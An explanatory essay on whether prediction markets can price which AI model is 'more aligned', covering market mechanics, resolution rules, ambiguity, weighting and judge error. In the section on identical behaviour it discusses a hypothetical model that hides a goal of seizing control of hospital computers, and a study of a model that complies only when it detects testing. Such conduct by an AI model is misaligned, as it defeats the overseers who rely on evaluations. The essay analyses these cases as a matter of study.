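# Can prediction markets price how aligned an AI system is?

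## How prediction markets work and what alignment means

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually one dollar, if a stated claim comes true. Traders have used such contracts to bet on American elections since 1988, when academics at the University of Iowa opened the Iowa Electronic Markets. Many people read the prices as forecasts. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's aims and behavior match what its designers, its users or people at large intend or value. Buyers, regulators and researchers would like to know which AI systems are more aligned, and a market price is one possible way to find out.

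A prediction market could offer a contract on the claim "Model A is more aligned than model B on 31 December", where A and B are two AI systems on public sale. A Yes contract pays its holder $1 if the claim holds and nothing if it fails. Deciding whether the claim holds is called resolution, and the written rules on what counts as Yes are the resolution criteria. The criteria often name a resolution source, which is a publication, leaderboard or official body whose statement determines the outcome. Whoever applies the criteria is the judge, which can be a person, a panel, a vote or an AI model. For a contract on tomorrow's temperature, the judge only has to read a published figure. A contract on alignment would need interpretation, which makes it a judged market.

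### From a trade to a probability

Suppose the Yes contract trades at 55 cents and a trader thinks the claim has a 70% chance of resolving Yes. Each contract is worth 70 cents to her on average, so she expects to gain 15 cents on each one she buys. If she buys a hundred for $55, she gains $45 if the claim resolves Yes and loses $55 if it resolves No, for an expected gain of 0.7 × $45 − 0.3 × $55 = $15. Another trader, who puts the chance of Yes at 40%, buys No. A No contract costs 45 cents because one Yes and one No contract together always pay exactly $1. It is worth 60 cents to him on average, so he also expects to gain 15 cents per contract.

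Her purchases push the price up, and she stops buying at 70 cents, where she no longer expects a profit. This is the basic reason for reading a price as a probability. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues in a FAQ on prediction markets that either a market's prices are at least as accurate over time as the best known expert, or anyone can get rich by betting on what that expert predicts.

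The argument depends on traders having enough money and incentive to trade, and Alexander lists several things that deter them. Fees wipe out small gains, and a long wait makes them less worthwhile. If 31 December is a year away, a trader who believes the probability is 57% can expect to make 2 cents on a 55-cent contract. That is a return of under 4%, and Alexander estimates that the stock market returns about 5% a year, so the trader leaves the price where it is. A trader who suspects that the platform will resolve the contract wrongly has another reason not to trade.

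Even without fees or delays, the price can differ from traders' average belief. Charles Manski's *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2004) considers traders who have fixed budgets, unrelated in size to their opinions, and who want the highest expected payoff. Each trader puts their whole budget on Yes if they think the probability is above the price, and on No if they think it is below. Every Yes contract is matched with a No contract, and the pair costs a dollar. At a price of 55 cents, 55% of the money must therefore be on Yes. Since budgets are unrelated to opinions, 55% of the traders must think the chance is higher than 55%.

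The price does not show how far above or below it traders' beliefs lie. At one extreme, 55% of traders hold beliefs barely above 0.55 and the other 45% think the claim almost impossible, so the average belief is about 0.55 × 0.55, or 0.30. At the other, 45% hold beliefs just below 0.55 and the rest are nearly certain of Yes, so the average is about 0.45 × 0.55 + 0.55, or 0.80. In general, at a price *p* the average belief can lie anywhere between *p*² and 2*p* − *p*². This range is narrow when the price is near 0 or 1. For example, a price of 95 cents puts the average between roughly 0.90 and 0.998. The range is widest at 50 cents, which is about where a contract on two closely matched models would trade. Manski also showed that the result holds even if traders learn from the price, provided that nobody's revised belief crosses to the other side of it.

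Traders' budgets also affect the price when they are correlated with opinions. If nine traders with $100 each put the chance of Yes at 30%, and a tenth with $1,100 puts it at 90%, then $1,100 of the $2,000 in the market goes on Yes and the price settles at 55 cents. The average belief among the ten is 36%.

How much this matters depends on how people bet, and few stake everything they have on one opinion. In *Five Open Questions About Prediction Markets*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) model more cautious traders, who buy *w*(*e* − *p*) / (*p*(1 − *p*)) contracts, where *w* is the trader's wealth, *e* her belief and *p* the price. With $1,000 and a belief of 70%, a trader facing a price of 55 cents would buy about 606 contracts for $333 and keep the rest of her money. If everyone bets this way and there are no fees, purchases and sales balance when the price equals the average belief weighted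 by wealth. For the ten traders above, that price is 63 cents. If all ten were equally rich, it would equal their simple average belief. Wolfers and Zitzewitz report that biases of Manski's kind are generally quite small across a broader class of models. A price of 55 cents is then a fair summary of opinion weighted by money, but a poor guide to how many people hold each view. In a small market with one or two rich participants, the weighting could matter a good deal.

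### Who resolves the contract

All of this assumes that somebody pays out correctly at the end. The best-known forecasting platforms give that job to quite different people.

Kalshi, an American exchange, resolves its own contracts. According to Kalshi's help page *Market Outcomes*, each contract's terms set out the rules and the source of information, and the company applies them after the contract expires. This takes from one hour to more than twelve, depending mostly on when the source's data arrive. The contract terms also allow Kalshi to review the outcome before paying. According to DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*, a committee of Kalshi's board can rule on ambiguous or disputed cases, and the company can settle a contract at its last traded price if it considers the outcome unresolvable. If Kalshi settled the contract on models A and B this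 way, Yes holders would receive 55 cents, the last traded price, without any finding about either model.

To settle a bet on Polymarket, which runs on cryptocurrency, someone proposes the winning outcome and posts a bond, typically $750. The proposal stands if nobody disputes it within two hours. Holders of UMA, a separate cryptocurrency, vote on the outcome only if there is a second dispute. For bets on whether an asset's price will go up or down, Polymarket instead uses a formula that compares two readings from a data feed, so nobody has to interpret the result.

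On Manifold, where people bet play money, a question's creator normally resolves it and may use personal judgement. Manifold presents this as an advantage because it allows questions as subjective as whether the creator will enjoy something. Moderators step in only in exceptional cases. Under Manifold's guidance, they may correct a resolution that everyone agrees contradicts the criteria, but should leave one that is defensible, "even if poorly". Without detailed criteria, almost any ruling on which of two models is more aligned would be defensible, so traders would in effect be forecasting the creator's opinion.

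Metaculus has no trading and does not call itself a prediction market. Forecasters enter probabilities directly, and the site publishes their median, giving recent forecasts more weight. Forecasters do not stake a budget, so Manski's difficulty with budgets does not arise. Only the site's administrators can resolve a question. They can declare it Ambiguous if the facts remain too unclear, or annul it if one of its assumptions does not hold. In both cases, nobody gets a score.

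Metaculus is also the strictest of the four about which questions it accepts. Its *Question writing and submission guidelines* say that staff will reject a question that would take more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless it is important enough. They also recommend a test, which they credit to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, of whether a genuine clairvoyant could look into the future and say definitively whether the criteria were met. One example that struggles to pass is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" The guidelines advise replacing such questions with several specific, testable ones. A clairvoyant asked to judge the alignment of models A and B would have similar trouble, and would probably first need to know whom the models are supposed to be aligned with.

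### Aligned with whom

People use the word in at least three senses, and they can disagree about the same pair of models without disagreeing about any fact.

In the first sense, an aligned model does what its developer intends. Suppose models A and B are shopping assistants, and both developers want their assistant to recommend the company's own brand whenever that brand is good enough. Model A does this reliably, but model B ignores the instruction and recommends whatever suits the customer best at the lowest price. Model A is more aligned in this sense, so the contract should resolve Yes.

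The second sense of alignment concerns the interests of the person using the model. By this standard B is more aligned, because its customers get better goods for less money, and the contract should resolve No. A customer's interests also differ from his requests. For example, a model that always tells him an expensive purchase was a brilliant idea may please him, but it doesn't serve his interests.

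The third sense of alignment is alignment with broader human values, which include the interests of people outside the conversation. Suppose a customer asks the same two models for a weedkiller that will destroy his neighbour's hedge and leave no trace. Model B, devoted to its customer, names a product, while Model A declines. A is more aligned in this exchange because the neighbour's interests also count, though a judge would still have to weigh this against A's habit of steering customers towards worse purchases.

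Alignment in all of these senses is different from capability, which is how well a system can do things. If model A recommends an unsafe ladder because it misread the load rating, it lacks a skill. If it read the rating correctly and recommended the ladder for its higher profit margin, it has the skill and is using it against the customer. The customer sees the same recommendation in both cases, which is one reason the two problems are hard to tell apart from outside. A model also lacks capability if it tries to follow its developer's instructions but makes mistakes, or if it would spare the neighbour's hedge but doesn't understand what the customer is planning. Greater capability does not guarantee better aims, and it makes bad aims more dangerous because the system can do more to achieve them.

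Alignment is also different from the safety of a company's practices, such as testing models before release, protecting them against theft and reporting incidents promptly. Good practices presumably make aligned models more likely. But a careful company can still release a model that flatters its users, defies its developer's instructions or helps with harmful requests, and a careless company can release an aligned model by luck. Even a well-compiled ranking of companies by their safety policies would therefore be the wrong source for resolving a contract that compares the alignment of two models.

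### Why anyone would want the price

The most obvious use of these prices is to compare models. A hospital choosing between models A and B to draft letters to patients probably cannot test either one thoroughly, and a price of 90 cents on one being more aligned than the other would give its purchasing staff information that marketing material would not. A regulator with few inspectors could look first at the models that traders rate worst. When a developer announces that its new model is its most aligned yet, a contract on that claim lets sceptics bet against it and creates a dated public record of how much money was bet on each side. Alexander's FAQ argues more generally that a market price gives everyone a single number to refer to, so readers need not decide which of several disagreeing experts to trust.

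In *Issues In Information Market Design*, the economist Robin Hanson recommends using markets for the questions that can most influence important decisions. Whether an AI system is aligned seems to be such a question. He also limits them to topics on which the truth can be determined later, and it is much less clear that alignment meets this condition.

The large platforms have mostly stayed away from such questions. In January 2026, Alexander reviewed them in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. Trading had grown from millions to billions of dollars a month, but sports made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's, and he did not feel that the markets had changed society as he had once expected. As one of four possible explanations, he guessed that the platforms do not have the right questions. His list of questions that important disagreements depend on included "Will AI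 be misaligned?", whether the AI boom is a bubble, and whether selling chips to China will help it win the AI race. He wrote that some of these questions have long horizons, some are conditional on other events, and some are hard to resolve, and that platforms have little reason to work on these problems while sports betting is so profitable.

Lack of interest among traders is the easier problem to solve. Wolfers and Zitzewitz noted that trading on one early exchange fell quickly as the topics became more specialised. They also explained that experts alone cannot sustain a market, because if everybody trades only for profit, an offer to sell gives others a reason not to buy. Hanson proposed that a sponsor fund an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and on average loses money to traders with new information. A foundation or a government could fund one for a market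 on alignment.

A subsidy does not make a claim easier to resolve, however. Wolfers and Zitzewitz point out that the outcomes people care about are often impossible to write into a contract, and give the example of crime in Baghdad. The target property, which is what a reader wants to know, is the amount of crime. The contract would have to rely on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the target, and the obvious one is the number of reported crimes. That number may have tracked actual crime well enough in the past, but beyond some point reports may fall as crime rises. Once money depends on the number, anyone who can influence it also has a reason to do so.

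## Why "more aligned" is unclear

People largely agree on what crime is, even if reported crime is a poor proxy for it in Baghdad. They agree much less on what "more aligned" means. The phrase has several senses and no sharp boundary, and whether it applies to a model can depend on how people use that model. It covers several qualities with no agreed weights, and it may depend on aims that nobody can observe. Better wording fixes some of these defects completely but does little for others.

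### Several senses

A word is ambiguous if it has more than one meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Vagueness* gives the example of "child", which can mean offspring of any age or only young offspring. Both are ordinary uses, so a speaker can clear this up by saying which she meant. "Aligned" is ambiguous in the same way, as the example of the two shopping assistants showed. Criteria that name whose intentions or interests count remove this ambiguity.

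*Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* quotes a passage in which the AI developer Anthropic describes Claude Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model to date "on essentially every dimension we can measure", but also as probably the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. Both can be true because a more capable model can do more harm when it fails. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* recounts Anthropic's comparison of the model to a careful, seasoned mountaineering guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice does, presumably by leading them up harder mountains. Anthropic's risk report adds that the model works more autonomously than any earlier one.

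Suppose traders could have bet on whether Mythos Preview was more aligned than an older Claude model. A trader who took "more aligned" to mean "better behaved" would have bought Yes, and one who took it to mean "less likely to cause a disaster through bad aims" would have bought No. Both could have been right about the models. One extra clause in the contract's criteria could have specified which meaning applied.

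### One model in different circumstances

A comparison depends on circumstances if it holds in one setting and fails in another. A model's name does not specify the setting, and sometimes does not even identify a separate model. Anthropic's (2026) system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model, describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as configurations of a single model. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, their successors differ only in that Fable has classifiers, programs that screen inputs or outputs. If the classifiers block a harmful request that Mythos would have answered, Fable does less harm, although the underlying model has the same aims.

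A model's behavior also depends on its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the user's first message. Anthropic reports that it largely dealt with some child-safety problems by updating the system prompt on claude.ai, its chat site. A hospital that ran the same model with its own prompt would not automatically get that fix.

A ranking can also reverse when people change how much they use the models for each kind of work. Suppose A behaves badly in 1% of chats and in 6% of tasks that use tools such as email and a web browser. B behaves badly in 2% of chats and 4% of tool tasks. If 70% of use is chat, A's overall rate is 2.5% and B's is 2.6%, so A is ahead. If half of use is chat, the rates are 3.5% and 3%, and B is ahead. A leads only while chats make up more than two-thirds of use. The contract's leader could therefore change before 31 December because customers changed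 their habits, even if neither model changed.

The criteria can fix this defect by naming the version, the system prompt, the tools and the mix of tasks. But the price is then of little use to you unless you use the models in roughly that way.

### No sharp boundary

A word is vague if it has borderline cases. A man who is 1.8 metres tall is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and measuring him again won't settle the question. Judgements of honesty have borderline cases too. Suppose model A tells a customer that there are "only a few" ladders left when the warehouse holds forty. People who know the number may still disagree about whether the answer was dishonest. If the contract counts dishonest answers and the two models are otherwise tied, the judgement of this answer decides who gets paid.

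A speaker cannot make "child" precise by announcing that she meant "anyone under eighteen", because that is not one of the word's ordinary meanings. She can still adopt it as a cut-off if she is open about departing from normal usage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests judging such cut-offs by how simple and useful they are and how much ordinary usage they preserve. A contract could count "a few" as at most ten, for example, but this approach has limits. Someone who stipulates that "decapitate" means "remove a head" can say whether cutting one head off a two-headed man decapitates him, but she is no longer answering the original question.

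Borderline cases that no drafter thought of will also turn up. Alexander reviewed a series of disputed contracts in Astral Codex Ten, including one on whether Volodymyr Zelensky had worn a suit, and concluded that "you just can't specify every possible state of the world beforehand".

However, vagueness only matters when two systems are close. If A misleads customers in 300 conversations out of a thousand and B does so in ten, forty doubtful cases cannot change the order. The philosopher John Broome, in a chapter of a volume edited by Andersson and Herlitz, uses a theory called supervaluation, which makes this exact. Each acceptable way of making a vague word precise is a "sharpening", and a claim is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening. "B is more honest than A" is definitely true here, because B misleads customers less often wherever one draws the line.

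### Several dimensions and no agreed weights

Suppose the boundaries are sharp and a trusted laboratory has scored both models from 0 to 1 on honesty, harm avoidance and acceptance of oversight. A scores 0.90, 0.70 and 0.80, and B scores 0.80, 0.85 and 0.75. Which model is more aligned depends on how much each measure counts.

| Weights on honesty, harm avoidance, oversight | A | B | More aligned |
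|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | tie |
| 2, 1, 1 | 0.825 | 0.80 | A |
| 1, 2, 1 | 0.775 | 0.8125 | B |
| 1, 1, 2 | 0.80 | 0.7875 | A |

If *h* is the share of the total weight on honesty and *v* the share on harm avoidance, A's lead over B is 0.10*h* − 0.15*v* + 0.05(1 − *h* − *v*). A leads when *v* is less than 0.25 + 0.25*h*. If every combination of weights were equally likely, A would win 55% of the time. So a price of 55 cents could come from traders who know all six scores exactly and are unsure only which weights the judge will use.

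Equal weights are not neutral, because the ranking they produce depends on how hard each test is. If the laboratory switched to a harder test of harm avoidance that doubled both models' failure rates, the scores on it would fall to 0.40 and 0.70. With equal weights, B would then win by 0.75 to 0.70, although neither model had changed.

Mixed results like these also occur in practice. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures but slightly worse on a few, including susceptibility to harmful system prompts.

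Philosophers have studied this structure in comparisons between careers and between artists. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Neither seems more creative than the other, but calling them equal also seems wrong. Chang tests whether two options are equal by slightly improving one of them. If a legal career and a career in philosophy were exactly equally good, adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary would make the legal career better, and most people don't think it would.

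The same test applies to A and B. Suppose an expert has studied both models at length and thinks neither is more aligned. If she thought they were exactly equal, raising A's honesty score from 0.90 to 0.91 would have to make her judge A more aligned, but it probably wouldn't.

There are several accounts of such cases, and they have different consequences for traders. A market might offer one contract on "A is more aligned than B" and another on "B is more aligned than A".

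- Chang's view is that the two things are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Both claims are then false, and both contracts should resolve No.
- Broome thinks that such cases are nothing more than vagueness. Neither claim is then definitely true or definitely false, which seems to favour voiding both contracts or paying a fraction.
- Others hold that one model is in fact better, or they are exactly equal, and we cannot tell which. Unless they are equal, one of the contracts should pay in full, but the judge has no way of knowing which.

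The dispute is still open, so a contract's criteria have to state what happens if neither model is better. Chang argues that Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable, because one could make Michelangelo worse by tiny steps until he was a terrible sculptor, whom Mozart clearly beats, and no single step seems enough to turn an impossible comparison into a possible one. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, replies that this relies on the vagueness of "comparable", like the argument that removing a single grain never turns a heap into something else. Broome's case originally relied on a principle about comparisons that he now accepts is not true in general, after Elson and others found counterexamples.

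Criteria can also fix the weights, so that anyone with the scores can work out the result, but that result may not answer the original question. In a later chapter in Andersson and Herlitz's volume, Chang argues that stipulation settles cases of vagueness but not hard comparisons. Declaring that banking is a better career than interior design leaves the question of which is better as open as before, and Chang calls what is left unresolved "resolutional remainder". Broome would presumably disagree, but on either view, a hospital that cares most about avoiding harm should still choose B even if a contract that gives honesty double weight pays out on A.

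### The argument from "no single fact"

These defects suggest an argument that no market could price alignment at all:

1. A price is the probability of a fact.
2. "More aligned" names no single fact.
3. So no price can be the probability that one model is more aligned than another.

The first premise needs revising for two reasons. Traders' budgets can make a price differ from their average belief. Traders are also paid according to how the contract resolves, so they try to predict whether it will resolve Yes. That is an ordinary fact that a market can put a probability on, however vague the criteria are.

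Some philosophers doubt that ordinary probability applies to vague claims, but it still applies to bets on how a judge will rule on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Stephen Schiffer's view that if Donald is borderline old and borderline bald, we should be as confident that he is both as we are of each claim alone. Suppose "A is more honest than B" and "A avoids harm better than B" are both borderline, and a trader gives each 50%. On Schiffer's view, she should also give 50% to both being true. But if a judge must rule Yes or No on each, and each ruling independently has a 50% chance of being Yes, both will be Yes only 25% of the time. A trader who paid 50 cents for a contract that pays $1 if both rulings are Yes would lose money on average.

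So a price is possible, but that doesn't show that the price is informative about alignment. A defender of the argument can restate the first premise to say that a price is informative about alignment only if the market's resolution depends on some fact about alignment. That version seems right, so the argument now depends on the second premise.

For A and B, the second premise is true. Their order depends on the weights, and no fact about the models determines which weights to use. But some pairs of models can still be ranked. Suppose a model C scores 0.89 on honesty, 0.88 on harm avoidance and 0.85 on oversight. C scores higher than B on every measure, so it ranks higher under any weighting. Compared with A, C scores 0.01 lower on honesty, 0.18 higher on harm avoidance and 0.05 higher on oversight, so A ranks higher only if honesty gets more than five-sixths of the total weight. If no reasonable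 person would give honesty that much weight, C is more aligned than A as well.

The result is a partial ordering that ranks C above both A and B but does not rank A against B. This fits Broome's use of supervaluation if each reasonable weighting counts as a sharpening. It also fits a proposal by Wlodek Rabinowicz, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Incommensurable Values* describes. For Rabinowicz, one thing is better than another if reason requires us to prefer it, and two things are on a par if reason permits either preference.

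A market can price claims of this kind. Before the laboratory publishes its scores, traders could bet on "C will beat A under every weighting that gives no measure more than half the total". A price of 70 cents would reflect uncertainty about how the models will score, which is what a buyer wants to know, and would not depend on guesses about the judge's weights.

The reply shows that some comparisons of alignment can have a price, but it leaves many unpriced. If two models' results on different measures were unrelated and never tied, one model would win on all of three measures a quarter of the time, and on all of ten measures only once in 512. Real scores are probably correlated, which makes it more common for one model to win on every measure. Even so, adding measures to make a contract more complete makes a clear winner less likely. The models buyers are deciding between are also often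 close in alignment. Anthropic ranked Mythos 5 slightly behind Mythos Preview and ahead of most earlier Claude models, but called it only "roughly comparable" to Opus 4.8.

If a system must do at least as well as another on every measure to count as more aligned, a tiny change in one score can also change the verdict. Chang discusses the Pareto rule, which economists use to judge situations when one person's well-being cannot be weighed against another's. The rule cannot rank a situation where you have 10 and I have 9 against one where you have 9 and I have 10, but if your 9 rises to 10, the second situation becomes better. Similarly, C does not count as more aligned than A with an honesty score of 0.89, but at 0.90 it would match A on honesty and beat it on every other measure, so a lot of money could depend on a difference of 0.01.

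The wording of such a rule matters. The philosopher Brian Hedden notes that many authors require the winner to be "not worse" in every other respect, when they should require it to be "at least as good". The two requirements are equivalent for numerical scores. But if a panel finds two models on a par in honesty (neither better, worse nor equal), each is "not worse" than the other without being "at least as good". Hedden shows that the "not worse" version can then rank things in a circle, so that each is better than the next and the last is better than the first.

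### Identical behaviour and different aims

Now suppose A and B have given identical answers in every test and conversation so far. A wants the hospital's patients to do well. B wants as much control over the hospital's computers as it can get, and behaves well because it expects the staff to give more access to a model they trust. Most people would call A more aligned.

This case has none of the earlier defects. The sense of "aligned" is clear, the circumstances are the same, nothing is borderline, and there are no scores to weigh against each other. A single fact makes A more aligned, so the second premise of the impossibility argument is false here. But the judge cannot observe that fact. If the criteria refer to behaviour, the models tie and the contract resolves No. If they refer to aims, they describe the right thing, but the judge cannot find out what the models' aims are.

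*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) defines two hypotheses about a model's alignment as equivalent under a set of tests if they give the same probability to every result the tests could produce. No analysis of the results can tell equivalent hypotheses apart, even if they predict very different behavior in situations the tests don't cover. Any set of tests is finite, so there are always such situations. The paper proves that if a model can detect signs that it is being tested and adapt to them, good results show only that it complies under test conditions. To show that such a model can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model that complied perfectly when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation and behaved differently when the prompt only implied one. The model was deliberately trained to do this, so it is not evidence of how common such models are.

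Tests are still useful because they can expose bad behaviour, and a wider range of tests might include the situation in which B would act differently. If the two models would behave identically in every possible situation, the hospital would probably lose nothing by choosing B, and some people would deny that the models' aims differed at all. The concern is that B will act differently once it has enough access.

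New kinds of evidence can reveal hidden facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions murder inquiries that stalled because the suspect had an identical twin, until detectives learned that twins have different fingerprints. The detectives needed that evidence rather than a new definition of "murderer". Santos-Grueiro likewise concludes that verifying alignment would require information beyond a model's inputs and outputs, such as signals from its internal workings. If researchers learn to read a model's aims from those signals, a contract could name their method as its resolution source. Until then, an engineer who somehow knew B's aims would have no reason to bet on A unless she expected the judge to discover them before 31 December.

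## What a price means when a judge settles the contract

Like every trader in a judged market, the engineer who knows B's aims is paid according to the judge's ruling, even if the ruling is wrong. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on how prediction markets settle, points out that a wrong answer at resolution both misreports a fact and changes who gets the money. The price is therefore, at best, the probability that the judge will say Yes. How much we can learn from it about the models depends on how accurate the judge is.

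### From the price back to the truth

Suppose for now that there is a fact about whether model A is more aligned than model B. Let *q* be the probability that the claim is true, *s* the chance that the judge says Yes if it is true, and *f* the chance that the judge says Yes if it is false. The judge can arrive at Yes by recognising a true claim, which has probability *qs*, or by wrongly accepting a false one, which has probability (1 − *q*)*f*. The price *p* is the sum:

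*p* = *qs* + (1 − *q*)*f* = *f* + (*s* − *f*)*q*

The price is *f* if everyone is sure the claim is false and *s* if everyone is sure it is true. In between, a change in *q* moves the price by only *s* − *f* times that change.

With a careful judge (*s* = 0.9, *f* = 0.1), new evidence that raises *q* from 0.5 to 0.7 moves the price from 50 to 66 cents. With a poor judge (*s* = 0.6, *f* = 0.5), the same evidence moves the price from 55 to 57 cents, a change most readers would ignore. The price with the poor judge could not go above 60 cents even if every trader had proof that A was more aligned.

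A reader who knows *s* and *f* can calculate *q* from the price *p*, using *q* = (*p* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*). For the poor judge, a price of 57 cents gives 0.07 / 0.10, or 0.7. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and it can be used to estimate how many people have a disease from the share who test positive. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI models that mark other models' answers. In the paper's example, the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. The share of answers it accepts overstates a model's accuracy if the true figure is below 75% and understates it if the true figure is above 75%.

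A contract could have the correction built in. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) shows how to reward forecasters against a noisy verdict so that, on average, they earn what they would have earned against the truth. By the same method, a contract could pay (1 − *f*) / (*s* − *f*) dollars on Yes and charge its holder *f* / (*s* − *f*) dollars on No, which makes its average value exactly *q*. With the careful judge, it would pay $1.125 on Yes and charge 12.5 cents on No, which seems tolerable. With the poor judge, it would have to pay $5 on Yes and charge $5 on No. A trader who bought it for 70 cents would then have a 57% chance of gaining $4.30 and a 43% chance of losing $5.70, and the result would depend mostly on the judge's errors.

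No correction works if *s* = *f*. Liu and Chen prove that the verdict carries no information about the truth exactly when this holds. It holds for the two hospital models, which behave identically while B hides its aims. The judge sees the same evidence whether or not A is more aligned, and so is equally likely to say Yes in either case.

### Why readers rarely know *s* and *f*

Measuring a judge's error rates requires comparing its verdicts with answers already known to be right. Lee and colleagues consider a judge that recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, and accepts 30% of answers overall. They calculate that getting a confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points takes about 200 examples labelled by people. A judge closer to chance needs many more.

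Lee and colleagues assume that people can tell which answers are correct, as they can for a sum. But nobody has 200 pairs of AI models whose true order of alignment is known. Anyone who did would presumably have a reliable way to order them, and the contract could use that instead of the judge. Researchers could train some models to misbehave and count how many the judge catches, but this would measure the judge's error rate only for faults that somebody thought to plant. *Replication Markets* (2020), which describes a project on forecasting whether scientific findings hold up when repeated, addresses the same problem under some assumptions. It uses all participants' forecasts across many questions to estimate a stand-in for the truth, along with the stand-in's error rates. This method replaces the judge with the forecasters, so it would not reveal the error rates of a judge who rules on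 a single contract.

Small errors in estimating *s* and *f* matter most when the judge is poor. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when *s* − *f* is small. Suppose the price is 57 cents and a reader believes that *s* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.5, and so infers that *q* = 0.7. The correct value of *q* would be 0.4 if *s* and *f* were both 0.03 higher than she believes, and 1.0 if they were both 0.03 lower.

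The price may also differ from the chance of a Yes for reasons unrelated to the judge. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) cites a Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. No traded at around 96 cents for months because buyers had to lock up their money until the contract settled. A 4-cent error in the price changes the inferred *q* by 5 points with the careful judge and 40 points with the poor one.

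Few readers would attempt any of this. Nechepurenko (2026) argues in *Price as Focal Point* that a market price influences people because it is public and easy to understand and cite, and that observers routinely treat it as an objective probability even when the signal behind it is fragile. A newspaper would probably report a price of 57 cents as a 57% chance that A is more aligned.

### What traders have reason to study

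An error rate can come from a careless judge or from uncertainty about what kind of judge will rule. Suppose the judge is either lenient, with *s* = 1.0 and *f* = 0.9, or strict, with *s* = 0.2 and *f* = 0.1. Traders think the two are equally likely, and they give the claim itself a 50% chance of being true.

| Chance of a Yes | Claim true | Claim false | Truth unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
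| Strict judge | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Type unknown | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

For a trader who doesn't know the judge's type, *s* is 0.6 and *f* is 0.5, as with the poor judge, so the contract is worth 55 cents. Learning whether A is more aligned would change her valuation by 5 cents, to 60 or 50, while learning the judge's type would change it by 40 cents, to 95 or 15.

Suppose a trader could test the models or investigate the judge for $1,000 each, and her trades don't move the price. She would have to trade 20,000 contracts to recover the cost of testing the models, but only 2,500 to recover the cost of investigating the judge. It would make sense for her to spend her time studying the judge's old rulings and public remarks.

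The reader then has to infer two unknowns from one price. If *L* is the probability that the judge is lenient, the price is 0.1 + 0.8*L* + 0.1*q*. A rise from 55 to 57 cents could mean that traders have become much more confident in A, with *q* going from 0.5 to 0.7, or equally that *L* has gone from 0.5 to 0.525 because the judge made a friendly remark about A's developer.

*Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, makes this argument without the algebra. Its author, who works in finance, looked at questions on Manifold, including one on whether Russia would use chemical or biological weapons that year. The author argues that if hedge funds took a serious interest in that question, they would research how sympathetic its creator had been to Russia or Ukraine, and the prices would then reflect the resolution process instead of reality.

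One trader replied that it is usually more profitable to ask the creator how they would rule in a hypothetical case than to guess. Another objected that the creator's answer is public, so there is more money in predicting it privately. The first trader agreed and admitted to sometimes betting on a guess, asking the question, and then betting again on the reply.

Public answers of this kind help readers because once everyone knows the judge is lenient, nobody can earn 40 cents by finding it out, and the price moves only with beliefs about the models. But it still moves very little, because a lenient judge says Yes to 90% of false claims. It would move more only if the judge were better at telling true claims from false ones.

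### Keynes's beauty contest

Critics of judged markets often compare them to a beauty contest, an analogy Keynes used for the stock market in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936). He described newspaper competitions in which readers picked the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize went to whoever came closest to the average choice of all the competitors. A competitor who wants to win picks the faces he expects others to pick, whatever his own taste. Since the others are doing the same, he has to work out "what average opinion expects the average opinion to be", and Keynes believed that some people carry this reasoning further.

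In *Guessing Games*, the economist Rajiv Sethi describes an experiment by Rosemarie Nagel that shows how far people take this reasoning. Everyone in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to half the average wins a prize. If the others choose at random, the average is about 50 and the best choice is 25. If everyone works that out, the best choice is 12.5, and so on down to zero, the only number everyone could choose without anyone having a reason to change. In practice, people rarely choose numbers close to zero, and those numbers never win. The winning number is often in the high teens, so the prize goes to people who correctly guess how many steps of this reasoning the others will take.

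In Keynes's beauty contest, the competitors' choices determine who wins. Betting on a judge's ruling doesn't necessarily work that way, because a judge who decides from the evidence and ignores the market will give the same ruling whatever traders believe. The way to predict that ruling is to examine what the judge will examine, which in this case is the models.

Some judges, however, have to predict each other's votes. Holders of the UMA currency vote on Polymarket's disputed contracts, and Astral Codex Ten explains that voters on the losing side forfeit the currency they staked to the winners. A voter who is 80% sure that A is more aligned but expects most others to vote No therefore does better financially by voting No. The system often works well, because when the facts are plain, voters naturally agree on the correct answer. Holders also have a reason to keep the votes trustworthy, since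 the currency loses value if people stop trusting them.

"More aligned" has no equally natural answer, so voters would need something else to converge on, such as a published ranking, a statement from Polymarket or the price itself. If they used the price, traders would be predicting votes that depended on their own trades. For the same two models, voters could then choose Yes because the price was 80 cents or No because it was 20 cents.

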